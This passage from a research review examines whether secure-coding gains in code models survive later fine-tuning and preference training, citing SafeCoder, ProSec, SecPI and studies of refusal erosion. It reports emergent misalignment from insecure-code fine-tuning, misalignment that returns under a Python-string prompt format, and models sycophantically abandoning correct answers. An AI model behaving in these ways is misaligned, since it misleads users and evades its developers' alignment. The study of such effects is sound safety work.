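| None | (Meta's instruction-tuned model) | 52.04 | 34.52 |
| SafeCoder | During instruction tuning | 42.88 | 31.44 |
| SafeCoder | After instruction tuning | 40.33 | 35.33 |
| ProSec | After instruction tuning | 26.04 | 39.89 |

Xu and colleagues compare the last figure, 26.04, with SafeCoder's 42.88 and conclude that security training is more effective on a finished model than during instruction tuning. But the two models were also trained on different security data. Using SafeCoder's data after instruction tuning instead of during it lowers the rate by only 2.6 points, and switching to ProSec's data then lowers it by another 14.3. About 85 per cent of the difference therefore comes with the change of data.

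I doubt that even the 2.6-point difference is due to position. The SafeCoder model in the second row began as the pretrained CodeLlama and learned to follow instructions from one public dataset, while the other two began from Meta's instruction-tuned version. When He and colleagues tested both kinds of tuned CodeLlama without security training, their vulnerable-code rates were 33.4 and 36.9 per cent, a difference of 3.5 points. The loss also changed, from SafeCoder's masked losses to SimPO, and the choice of loss can matter a great deal. When Xu and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on the same ProSec data with different losses, its vulnerable-code rate fell from 40.8 per cent to 25.4 with SimPO but only to 34.7 with DPO, although they had searched thoroughly for good settings only for SimPO.

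ProSec's data has an advantage partly because there is more of it. On Phi-3-mini, SafeCoder's data gave a rate of 33.1 per cent and the full ProSec set gave 25.0. A random subset of ProSec's data the same size as SafeCoder's gave 28.9, so about half of the advantage remained. Coverage seems to matter as well. When applied to CodeLlama after instruction tuning, the two datasets produced almost the same rate in Python (19.7 per cent for SafeCoder's and 20.0 for ProSec's). In Java, for which the commit search had found only 26 examples, the rates were 54.7 per cent for SafeCoder's and 26.9 for ProSec's.

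The size of these gains also depends on the test and the model. After training with SafeCoder's recipe, CodeLlama had a vulnerable-code rate of 9 per cent in SafeCoder's own evaluation but 43 per cent in Xu and colleagues' evaluation, even though they selected only combinations of language and CWE that SafeCoder covers. ProSec may also look better than it should on their benchmark, because the analyser that chose its training pairs comes from the same line of work. ProSec lowered the rate by 26 percentage points for CodeLlama, but by only 7 to 12 points for three other small models (Llama 3.2, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder).

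None of these models was trained further after its security training, so the table shows how much security each method added but not how much would survive later training. Putting security training last avoids this question only if no one trains the model again. A customer who fine-tunes a ProSec model on their company's own code, for example, might need to repeat the security training.

### A low rate with little working code

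The companion pairs turn out to be essential. Xu and colleagues kept the security pairs the same and varied the share of the available companion pairs that they included:

| Share of companion pairs | Vulnerable-code rate (%) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.92 | 15.28 |
| 0.3 | 27.54 | 42.13 |
| 0.7 | 25.58 | 45.12 |

The first model has by far the lowest vulnerability rate, but it solves only 15 per cent of ordinary coding problems, which makes it nearly useless. Choosing the companion pairs at random gave a similar result at the same share, with a vulnerability rate of 6.02 per cent and a utility of 12.30. Xu and colleagues measured security and utility on different tasks, so their figures don't show how many of the few working programs were secure.

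Such a model would be a misleading starting point for a retention study. If a later round of SFT restored its coding ability, raising utility from 15 to 45 per cent, while its vulnerable-code rate rose from 6 to 25 per cent, the model would be about as secure and as useful as the version with enough companion pairs. A researcher who tracked only the vulnerable-code rate would report that the model had forgotten most of its security training.

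### SecPI and the cost to a finished reasoning model

*SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) reports a less extreme loss of skill in reasoning models. The researchers added a short stage of SFT to four such models whose developers had finished training them. To build the training set, they took a tenth of a public collection of 487,000 coding problems and used a language model to select the 1,327 in which a security flaw could plausibly arise. The teacher model, DeepSeek R1, solved each problem under detailed instructions to name the CWEs that might apply, draft working code, check the draft against those CWEs and revise it. The four models then trained on the teacher's reasoning and code, with the instructions removed from the request, so that they would learn to reason about security without being told to. Training a 32-billion-parameter model cost less than $100.

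Wang and colleagues also tried giving the teacher the correct CWE for each problem. This was the best prompt for getting secure code from an untrained model, but it produced worse training data because the teacher no longer worked out the weakness itself. Examples of that reasoning matter for models that can write a defence but fail to notice that they need one. Unlike SafeCoder, SecPI also helped with weaknesses outside its training data. QwQ-32B improved on memory-safety tasks after training only on injection flaws, in which a program treats hostile input as a command.

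The evaluation used CWEval, which tests the same programs for function and security. Wang and colleagues report the share of programs that both worked and were secure, and the share of working programs that were secure. Dividing the first by the second gives the approximate share that worked, which the table includes. LiveCodeBench is a set of general programming problems. The table gives all figures as percentages, before and after SecPI.

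| Model | Working and secure | Working (approx.) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 48.2 → 62.2 | 84 → 71 | 59.4 → 52.6 |
| Qwen-32B, distilled | 46.9 → 54.1 | 74 → 63 | 53.2 → 55.3 |
| Qwen-14B, distilled | 29.6 → 37.1 | 55 → 49 | 52.0 → 45.0 |
| Llama-70B, distilled | 40.8 → 49.2 | 67 → 62 | 53.8 → 55.3 |

All four models wrote secure, working code more often, which is stronger evidence of a security gain than either SafeCoder or ProSec offers. But all four also produced fewer working programs on CWEval. For QwQ-32B, the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell by about 27 points. Roughly half of that drop became working, secure code, and the other half corresponds to the rise in programs that didn't work.

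On LiveCodeBench, QwQ-32B lost 6.8 points and the distilled Qwen-32B gained 2.1. QwQ-32B had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while the distilled model had learned by SFT on a stronger model's answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference, citing earlier research that found it difficult to train models further after reinforcement learning. If they are right, adding security training at the end would be especially harmful to the coding performance of current models, many of which finish with reinforcement learning.

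But the two models also differ in their earlier training. DeepSeek R1 wrote the security examples, and it had also written the data on which the distilled Qwen-32B learned to reason, so the new training text closely resembled the old for that model. QwQ-32B had not learned to reason from R1's output.

Runs with other teachers help to test both explanations. When QwQ-32B wrote the security examples, the distilled Qwen-32B fell from 53.2 to 46.8 on LiveCodeBench, about as much as QwQ-32B had lost with R1 as the teacher. (Wang and colleagues write that the distilled model improved with all three teachers, but their table shows this fall.) QwQ-32B lost less than it had with R1 when it was trained on its own answers (3.6 points) or on those of the distilled Qwen-32B (1.5 points). The match between teacher and student therefore seems to matter, but it can't be the only factor, because QwQ-32B should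 then have done best with its own answers.

The distilled Qwen-14B is evidence against the reinforcement-learning explanation, since it lost 7.0 points without having had that kind of training. Chance may also account for some of the differences, because Wang and colleagues made only one attempt at each LiveCodeBench problem. I think a short stage of security training can lower a finished model's general coding score by several points, but the cause is still unclear.

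When Wang and colleagues trained QwQ-32B on subsets of their data, its LiveCodeBench score fell from about 60 to 52 per cent within the first 437 examples and then levelled off, while security kept improving slowly. Using less data would therefore not necessarily have protected the model's other skills. Wang and colleagues suggest mixing in ordinary coding examples, as SafeCoder does.

The models did so badly on BaxBench, where the tasks are whole server applications, that Wang and colleagues first trained them on similar tasks and then added the security stage. Reversing the order would have made this part of the study a retention experiment, showing how much of the security gain survived ordinary SFT.

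### Starting preference training from a pretrained or a tuned model

Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, studied the choice of starting point more directly, though not for security. They took pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of five models with one to eight billion parameters and trained both versions further in the same sequence. Each model generated its own pairs of answers. For functional correctness, the better answer passed its tests and the worse one failed. A separate dataset targeted code quality. The models went through SFT on the better answers and then either DPO or BoNBoN, which combines imitating the best of several answers with a preference loss.

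The pretrained versions usually gained more, but they started from lower scores. On HumanEval, for example, the pretrained Llama 3 8B rose from 37.2 to 53.0 per cent with DPO. The instruction-tuned version fell from 61.0 to 56.1 per cent, though it still finished higher. Most of that fall came during the SFT before DPO, which lowered the score to 57.9 per cent. Further training can therefore damage an instruction-tuned model's coding ability even when the training examples favour code that passes tests. In other models the changes were small or went in different directions, and the instruction-tuned DeepSeek Coder 7B improved slightly.

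Some of the code-quality gains look larger as percentages than they are. The largest gain that Sivapiran and Uddin highlight is 75 per cent, for the pretrained CodeLlama 7B, but its score rose only from 0.48 to 0.84 on a ten-point scale. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B rose from 5.42 to 6.53, a smaller percentage gain that probably matters more. GPT-3.5 gave the scores, which cover instruction-following, readability, complexity, style and explanation.

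None of the five categories is security, and Sivapiran and Uddin report no vulnerable-code rates for either starting point. They use safe password storage as an example in their motivation and mention security in a hypothetical question to 30 practitioners. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Sivapiran, 2026), the thesis that contains the study, reports security improvements of 20 to 33 per cent when a model has ten attempts at each task. Those improvements come from a different method, POSec, which rewrites the prompt and does not change the model's weights.

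## The effect of later supervised fine-tuning

Suppose a company fine-tunes a security-aligned model on its support tickets. None of the tickets mention escaping user input, so they don't contradict the model's habit of doing it. The model may still write vulnerable code more often afterwards, because the training changes weights that it also uses to write web pages, and the SFT loss has no term that protects the old behaviour.

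No published study seems to have measured how often a security-aligned code model writes vulnerable code before and after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from models without separate security training and from research on refusals.

### How unrelated data can weaken a habit

Take the comment function again, and let g be the log-odds that the model escapes the comment: g = log π(s|x) − log π(v|x). An SFT step on a training example z moves the weights by −η∇L(z). Here L(z) is the loss on the example, ∇L(z) is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. To a first approximation, the step changes g by

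Δg ≈ −η ∇g · ∇L(z).

If the dot product is zero, learning from the ticket has no effect on escaping. If it is positive, the same step that makes the ticket's answer more likely makes escaping less likely. Ordinary SFT does nothing to keep the product at zero. (Mixing security examples into the data would push g back up.)

Across many examples, positive and negative effects may largely cancel. If one outweighs the other, the habit gradually strengthens or weakens. Suppose the model starts by escaping 90 per cent of the time and the average step lowers g by 0.001. After 1,000 steps it escapes 77 per cent of the time, and after 3,000 steps 31 per cent. Training for three epochs (passes through the data) instead of one would produce that difference, and a higher learning rate makes each step larger. Real training is less regular because the gradients change with the weights and shrink as the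 model fits the data.

Fine-tuning changes a model more when the model finds the training text less predictable. If the model gives the next token in the answer a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is −(1 − p), which is close to zero for a token the model expected. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, tested whether this affects forgetting. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, once with the reference solutions and once with correct solutions the model had written itself. Perplexity, which is higher for text the model finds less predictable, averaged 4.83 for the reference solutions and 1.16 for the model's own.

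The model's scores on mathematics, science and database queries fell by an average of 35 per cent in relative terms after training on the reference solutions, but rose by 3 per cent after training on its own solutions. The average fall almost disappeared when the researchers used the reference solutions but left tokens with a perplexity above 2.5, roughly a fifth to a quarter of them, out of the loss. None of the tests measured secure coding, but the result suggests that training on a company's old code, written in a style the model would rarely use, could do more damage than training on the same number of model-written examples.

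### Fine-tuning on online comments

In *SoK*, a different group, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), looked for such side effects in the code itself. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model, on comments from Google's Civil Comments collection. One training set had 2,000 toxic comments, the other had 2,000 benign comments of similar length, and neither contained code. They varied the number of epochs, the learning rate and the size of the LoRA weights. They report 17 model variants, but their results list 16 fine-tuned models and the two originals.

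Each model answered the HumanEval problems five times. The researchers then checked the programs with two static analysers, Bandit, which looks for security flaws in Python, and Pylint, which looks for programming mistakes of all kinds. They counted only errors and warnings, and switched off several warnings unrelated to security.

Wu and colleagues report that vulnerabilities rose by 16 per cent after training on benign comments and by 34 per cent after toxic ones, while functional correctness stayed the same or improved. These are relative increases, so a rise of 16 per cent would take a rate of 10 per cent to 11.6 per cent. The table gives the rates for some of the individual models, in per cent. The combined rate, which they use to compare models, is the sum of the two analysers' rates.

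| Model | Comments | Epochs | Learning rate | Bandit | Pylint | Combined | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | – | – | 1.2 | 13.2 | 14.4 | 48.5 |
| Llama | benign | 1 | 0.00001 | 1.2 | 13.7 | 14.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama | benign | 8 | 0.00002 | 2.7 | 12.8 | 15.5 | 46.1 |
| Llama | toxic | 1 | 0.00001 | 1.0 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 41.6 |
| Llama | toxic | 8 | 0.00002 | 2.7 | 17.6 | 20.3 | 53.4 |
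| Qwen | none | – | – | 3.9 | 6.2 | 10.0 | 15.9 |
| Qwen | benign | 1 | 0.00001 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Qwen | benign | 1 | 0.00002 | 4.7 | 13.2 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| Qwen | benign | 8 | 0.00001 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| Qwen | toxic | 1 | 0.00001 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 12.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen | toxic | 1 | 0.00002 | 6.1 | 13.2 | 19.3 | 18.3 |
| Qwen | toxic | 8 | 0.00001 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 12.4 | 18.5 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models are more fragile, because toxic comments raised the rate by 27.3 per cent in Llama and 9.5 per cent in Qwen. These figures compare models trained on toxic comments with models trained on benign ones, so they leave out any damage that both kinds of comment did. Benign comments did more harm to Qwen. They raised its combined rate above the original model's by an average of 27 per cent over four runs, compared with 6 per cent for Llama over two, though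 a single Qwen run with a high learning rate accounts for much of Qwen's average.

The effect of longer training is also unclear. After eight epochs, the rate was 30.9 per cent higher with toxic comments than with benign ones in Llama and 24.2 per cent higher in Qwen, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that degradation grows with exposure. But the gap in Qwen widened because the model trained on benign comments had returned to its original rate, while the model trained on toxic comments was no worse than after one epoch. In Llama, the longer runs also used twice the learning rate and larger LoRA weights, so the number of epochs may not be the cause. The learning rate had the clearest effect of all the settings. Doubling it raised Qwen's combined rate after one epoch from 11.2 to 17.8 per cent with benign comments and from 12.4 to 19.3 per cent with toxic ones.

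Functional correctness also fell in three of the five fine-tuned Llama models, which solved fewer problems than the original. Qwen's score never fell, but it started at 15.9 per cent, less than half of what the much smaller CodeLlama 7B scored on HumanEval in SafeCoder's evaluation. A score this low for a coding model of its size suggests that many of its answers were in a form the tests could not run. Fine-tuning may have changed that form, which could affect both the number of problems solved and the number of warnings.

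The measured rise is weak evidence of a security loss for other reasons too. HumanEval's short puzzles give a model few chances to make the most serious mistakes. Many Pylint warnings concern ordinary bugs, and when Llama was trained on toxic comments for one epoch, the whole increase came from Pylint while its Bandit rate fell slightly. The significance tests compare toxic with benign training and leave out the original models, so they do not test the 16 per cent figure. They also use five rounds of answers from each trained model, so they do not measure how results would vary between training runs.

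Neither model had received security alignment, so the results belong in the top row of the four-arm test and cannot be used to measure how much of that alignment survives fine-tuning. They do make it plausible that fine-tuning on text without code can make a model's code somewhat worse, especially at a high learning rate.

### The same kind of training and refusals

Researchers have studied the side effects of fine-tuning much more thoroughly for refusals than for secure coding. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intended it to. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which seeks to explain this effect, reports that later experiments found severe losses after fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples.

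Researchers built a "danger direction" by fine-tuning a model on harmful answers and subtracting its original weights from the new ones. They built a "safety direction" the same way, using preference training on safe answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, and tracked how far its weights moved along each direction. The weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. A reward model's safety rating of the answers fell from about 5 to below 1.

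The rating dropped only from 5 to 4 while the weights covered most of the distance, then collapsed during the slower movement that followed. If secure coding behaves similarly, a short round of SFT could leave the vulnerable-code rate almost unchanged but bring the model close to the point where a second round does serious damage.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also score individual training examples. They calculate the change one gradient step on an example would make to the weights. The score is this change's projection on the danger direction minus its projection on the safety direction. This is similar to the dot product above, but it uses a measured direction in place of ∇g. Without a correction for the size of the step, examples with short answers got high scores even when they did little harm. A developer could adapt the method to secure coding by using a model trained on vulnerable programs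 to define the danger direction.

Fine-tuning on code can leave a model's refusals of openly harmful requests almost unchanged, even when the model loses other abilities. Wu, Tam and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on about 500 such requests from the AdvBench benchmark before and after fine-tuning on the MBPP reference solutions. It refused 98.5 per cent before and 98.8 per cent after. The same training cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 58 to 19 per cent, and even its score on MBPP from 51 to 40.

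That finding offers little reassurance about secure coding. Wu, Tam and colleagues suggest that learning to solve coding problems may not affect how a model responds to unsafe requests. Secure coding is more closely tied to the training data, because every new program the model imitates either contains a safeguard or leaves it out.

However, fine-tuning data on a similar subject does not always do the most damage. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on three sets of 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, two on cybersecurity and one on general topics. The general set weakened the model's refusal of malicious coding requests the most on all three benchmarks.

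In a related test, Tian and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three fine-tuned models. The classifiers could still separate harmful requests from benign ones almost perfectly, although the models now complied with over 96 per cent of the harmful ones. A code model could similarly stop writing secure code by default even if its activations still distinguish secure code from insecure code.

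Findings about refusal may not apply to secure coding. In the SecureForge study, Einstein and colleagues found that benign prompts led to vulnerable code more often than adversarial ones. They suggest that safety training has taught models to resist malicious users but has done little to prevent accidental flaws.

### Whether the first few tokens decide

One explanation for fragile refusals is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that opens with "I can't help" usually goes on to refuse, while one that opens with "Sure, here is" usually complies. Later SFT on helpful answers makes compliant openings more likely in general, so a small change in the first few tokens could turn a refusal into compliance.

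The account is incomplete even for refusals, because fine-tuning can damage the rest of a response as well as its opening. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen coding model on harmful cybersecurity examples and measured how likely it was to open with a refusal. For 32 requests that probability was above 90 per cent, but in 22 of these cases the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content.

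The few tokens that separate a secure program from a vulnerable one can appear anywhere in it, not just at the start. A web application may need one safeguard where it builds a page, another where it queries the database and a third where it stores a password. If each program has ten such points and the model handles each one safely 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 90 per cent of its programs are secure. If later training lowers the rate at each point to 96 per cent, only about 66 per cent are secure. Secure coding may therefore be harder to reverse by changing a few tokens, but small declines at many points could greatly reduce the share of secure programs.

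Early tokens probably still have some influence. A program that begins with `import html` is more likely to call `html.escape` later, and one that begins by importing a database library with safe defaults may avoid injection without other precautions. The effect should be stronger in reasoning models such as those trained with SecPI, which discuss possible weaknesses before they write any code. If later SFT taught such a model to reason more briefly, it could stop checking for weaknesses in its reasoning and lose much of the gain at once, much like a model that loses its opening refusal.

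### Later data that contains insecure code

Customers who fine-tune a coding model will often use code, and most code has not had a security review. In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025), Mou, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on CodeAlpaca, a public set of ordinary coding instructions and answers. The share of HumanEval problems the model solved rose from 14.5 to 20.3 per cent. On a set of 270 unfinished programs, the share of its completions without a vulnerability fell from 58.9 to 49.6 per cent. Its success rate at repairing vulnerable code fell from 43.0 to 6.1 per cent.

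Training on code that had passed a security check raised the share of safe completions to 76.3 per cent, and training on a mixture of this code and CodeAlpaca raised it to 74.8 per cent. The content of the code therefore mattered more than training on code in itself. However, training on the checked code lowered the model's repair rate for insecure programs to 24.5 per cent.

These results call for some caution because the language model that selected the secure training code also judged the completions, and it agreed with human experts in only 74 to 78 per cent of cases. Training on CodeAlpaca also raised the tested model's security score on CyberSecEval, a benchmark from outside the study, from 23.4 to 29.1, which contradicts the fall in safe completions. Mou and colleagues started from an ordinary chat model, so they too measured a change in its existing behaviour rather than the loss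 of an earlier security gain.

A line of research that began in 2025 fine-tunes models on data in which every program is insecure. Jan Betley and colleagues used about 6,000 answers to ordinary Python requests, each with a flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The models then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praise for Nazis or dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this behaviour emergent misalignment. It is distinct from both secure coding and refusal, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also separates it from a weaker tendency to refuse.

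The size of the effect depends on the model and the questions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) cites rates of roughly 20 per cent of answers for GPT-4o and 50 per cent for GPT-4.1. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the eight questions behind the 20 per cent figure had been picked for their interesting results, and that the rate was about 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

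Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to control for the general effect of fine-tuning. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both training runs. Misalignment appeared late in training, so the researchers could avoid it by stopping early and still keep an average of 93 per cent of what they call task performance.

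The task, though, was writing insecure code, so early stopping preserved the damage to secure coding. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 per cent of the insecure habit after eight training steps of 128 examples each, or about a thousand programs. A later dataset that contains only insecure code can evidently change a model's coding default very quickly, before any odd answers to other questions would alert its developer. Real datasets mix secure and insecure code, so the change should be slower and smaller.

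Researchers still dispute why the misalignment spreads so widely. Fine-tuning may erode the model's earlier alignment, or it may strengthen a specific tendency already present in the weights. Schreiber and Goldstein found evidence for erosion: models that were better aligned at the start lost more of their alignment, though they note that such models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. If that pattern extended to secure coding, training on careless data would weaken a security-aligned model's secure coding more than an ordinary model's.

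The user's apparent intention also seems to affect whether a model becomes misaligned. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The second group still learned from vulnerable programs, so the absence of misalignment is little evidence that their code was secure. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later showed that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching examples does give misaligned answers when the question mentions an educational purpose, as the training prompts had.

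The same researchers ran an experiment that resembles a retention test, but for an unwanted behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful chat answers. The misalignment could disappear on the usual questions, but it came back when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the original training data. Mixing the two kinds of data instead of using them in sequence had a similar result. With 20 per cent insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 22 per cent of its answers were misaligned when it was told to use the Python format.

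The later chat data changed how the models behaved in chat but left in place much of what they had learned about code. A security gain might survive chat fine-tuning for the same reason, since support tickets rarely resemble requests for a web page. That would fit the small effect of benign comments on Llama in Wu and colleagues' tests, and it would make later training on new code the greater danger. However, Dubiński and colleagues measured misaligned answers and did not measure how often the models wrote vulnerable code.

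A gain that survives in this way may also be narrow. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) reports that the improvements from three security methods, including SVEN, shrank severely after minor changes to the prompts, without any further training. After a later round of SFT, a model could still write secure code for requests worded like its security training but no longer do so for other requests. A retention test that reuses the training prompts would not detect this loss.

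## The effect of preference training

What a model learns from preference training depends on how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones. If the preferred answers escape user input more or less often than the rejected ones, the model's own code will tend to shift in the same direction, even if whoever chose the answers never thought about security.

ProSec showed that preference pairs chosen for security can halve the rate at which a model writes vulnerable code. Ordinary preference data rewards helpfulness or overall quality, which may or may not correlate with security.

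### One pair under DPO

For a better answer y_w and a worse answer y_l, the DPO loss is

L = −log σ( β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

with π_ref and σ as before. Each logarithm measures how much more likely an answer has become since the start of the stage, so the loss falls as the better answer gains on the worse one.

Suppose a judge (a person or a language model) compares the two comment functions and picks the shorter one, which lacks the escape. The vulnerable function is then y_w and the secure one y_l, and the expression inside σ equals β times the shift in log-odds towards the vulnerable function. At the start this expression is zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the model initially chose the secure function 90 per cent of the time, the loss is still 0.59 when the two functions have become equally likely, and 0.50 when the model chooses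 the secure function only 10 per cent of the time. Even then the gradient has 78 per cent of its initial strength, so training on this pair would keep pushing the model towards the vulnerable function well after its habit had reversed.

Judges are rarely so consistent. If a share q of many such comparisons favours the vulnerable function, the average loss is lowest when the log-odds have shifted towards it by ln(q/(1 − q))/β. With q at 60 per cent and β at 0.1, the model's escaping rate would fall from 90 per cent to about 14 per cent. If 60 per cent of comparisons favoured the secure function, the rate would rise to 99.8 per cent. This is the KL-regularised solution from the first section with the judge's preferences as the reward, and real training stops well short of it.

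The preference loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so the effects on escaping largely cancel when both answers escape the comment or neither does. This cancellation does not occur in SFT.

### What judges reward

Preference training can also change a trait that the judge never considers, provided the trait tends to occur in answers that the judge likes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for models that agree too readily with users. They show that the direction of the change depends on the covariance between the trait and the learned reward in the model's answers before training. Applied to escaping, with p for the share of answers that escape, the first-order change is

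Δp ≈ p(1 − p) · (r̄_s − r̄_v) / β,

where r̄_s and r̄_v are the average rewards of secure and vulnerable answers.

A gap between these averages has the same effect whatever causes it. A judge that rewards short, readable code may score the secure function lower for its extra import and function call. A judge that rewards thorough error handling may score secure programs higher because they often check their input as well, even if it never detects the flaw in the insecure ones. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) lists security and conciseness among the qualities developers want in code, and the two conflict in the comment function.

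In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges notice whether code is secure. They took vulnerable Python programs from CyberSecEval, had GPT-4o repair them and re-ran the static analysers to confirm the repairs. This gave 207 pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs. Three developers judged each pair, and their majority vote decided the result.

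The developers rated 73.9 per cent of the pairs equally secure, and none of them reported low confidence. Their overall score was 59.7 per cent, with each tie counted as half right. When they did pick one program as more secure, they were right about 87 per cent of the time, so they seldom preferred the vulnerable program on security grounds. In ordinary labelling, people who see no difference in security could choose based on length and readability instead.

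Language models did much better when the prompt asked about security. Mistral Large 2 chose the secure program in 99.5 per cent of pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 98.1 per cent. The judges that label ordinary preference data usually receive broader instructions, such as the four criteria in Tülu 3. When Liu and colleagues removed the security criterion for two smaller models they had trained as judges, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 82.6 per cent in the first and from 91.8 to 73.9 per cent in the second. A general criterion recovered most of the loss in the first and all of it in the second.

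Both judges favoured the secure program in most pairs, even when given no criterion. But each pair contained an original program and GPT-4o's repair of it, so the secure version may also have looked better in other ways. Pairs in real preference data often differ in their whole approach to the task, which makes a missing check easier to overlook.

Results for reward models are less encouraging. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested more than 50 of them on about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages, and reports that they have limited ability to judge security and other criteria beyond functional correctness. Preference labels from a strong language model may therefore push a code model towards security when the flaw is easy to see. With human labels and many reward models, the outcome probably depends on other differences between the answers.

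### Sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3

Some preference data is made without a judge. In the Olmo 3 pairs, for example, the larger Qwen 3 model's answer always counts as the better one. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that training on pairs made this way changed a trait that the pairs did not visibly contain.

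The trait was sycophantic agreement, measured in conversations about factual multiple-choice questions. After the model gave the right answer, the user objected, for instance by telling it to admit its mistake. The researchers counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer, using 1,000 questions and 11 objections. The 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model switched 12 per cent of the time after SFT and 32 per cent after DPO. The rate stayed about the same through reinforcement learning.

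Only 4 per cent of the preference examples had more than one turn. A search found 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none of them showed the model abandoning a right answer. The cause seems to have been that, of the two models that wrote the answers, Qwen3-32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on only these two models' answers raised Olmo 3's rate of giving in to 35 per cent, but swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, lowered it to 0.6 per cent. Both runs used the same answers, so this is strong evidence that the change came from which model's answers were labelled as better.

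Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models with answers from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. SFT on the better answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other preference losses, including the SimPO loss that ProSec uses, increased it at least as much as DPO did.

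If secure coding follows the same pattern, the outcome depends on which teacher writes secure code more often. Suppose the larger teacher escapes comments in 50 per cent of its answers and the smaller one in 60 per cent. In 20 per cent of pairs, only the larger teacher's answer escapes them, and in 30 per cent, only the smaller teacher's does. Of the pairs that differ, 60 per cent then favour the vulnerable function, as in the DPO example above. The larger teacher could escape comments less often if it attempted more ambitious programs with more places for a flaw.

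If the larger teacher escapes 60 per cent of the time and the smaller one 20 per cent, the secure function would be preferred six times as often as the insecure one among pairs where only one function escapes. Training on these pairs could improve even a student that already escapes 90 per cent of the time, although both teachers are worse. SFT on the larger teacher's answers would instead pull that student down towards 60 per cent. Running CWEval on both teachers before training would give a rough forecast of whether preference training will make the student more or less secure.

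Preference pairs that weaken secure coding may be easier to find than those that cause sycophancy. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 examples that an attribution method had flagged, with little effect on sycophancy. In code, the presence or absence of a safeguard is visible in the program itself, so an analyser or exploit test could find at least some of the pairs that favour the less secure program. These checks would miss any effect that came from prose or unrelated code.

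DPO does not always increase sycophancy. In the official Tülu 3 8B checkpoints, the sycophancy rate fell slightly between SFT and DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in the Tülu 3 preference data with answers from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. Developers can therefore use the same loss and prompts and get opposite changes in a trait they never measured.

### Answers to harmful requests

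The Olmo 3 checkpoints also show how refusals change between training stages. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave each of twelve 7B checkpoints 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. The table gives the percentage of final answers that provided harmful help.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
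|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1 | 39.2 |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7 | 32.8 |
| RL-Zero, instruction-following | 10.3 | 13.9 |
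| RL-Zero, general | 55.7 | 59.3 |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 20.2 | 25.8 |

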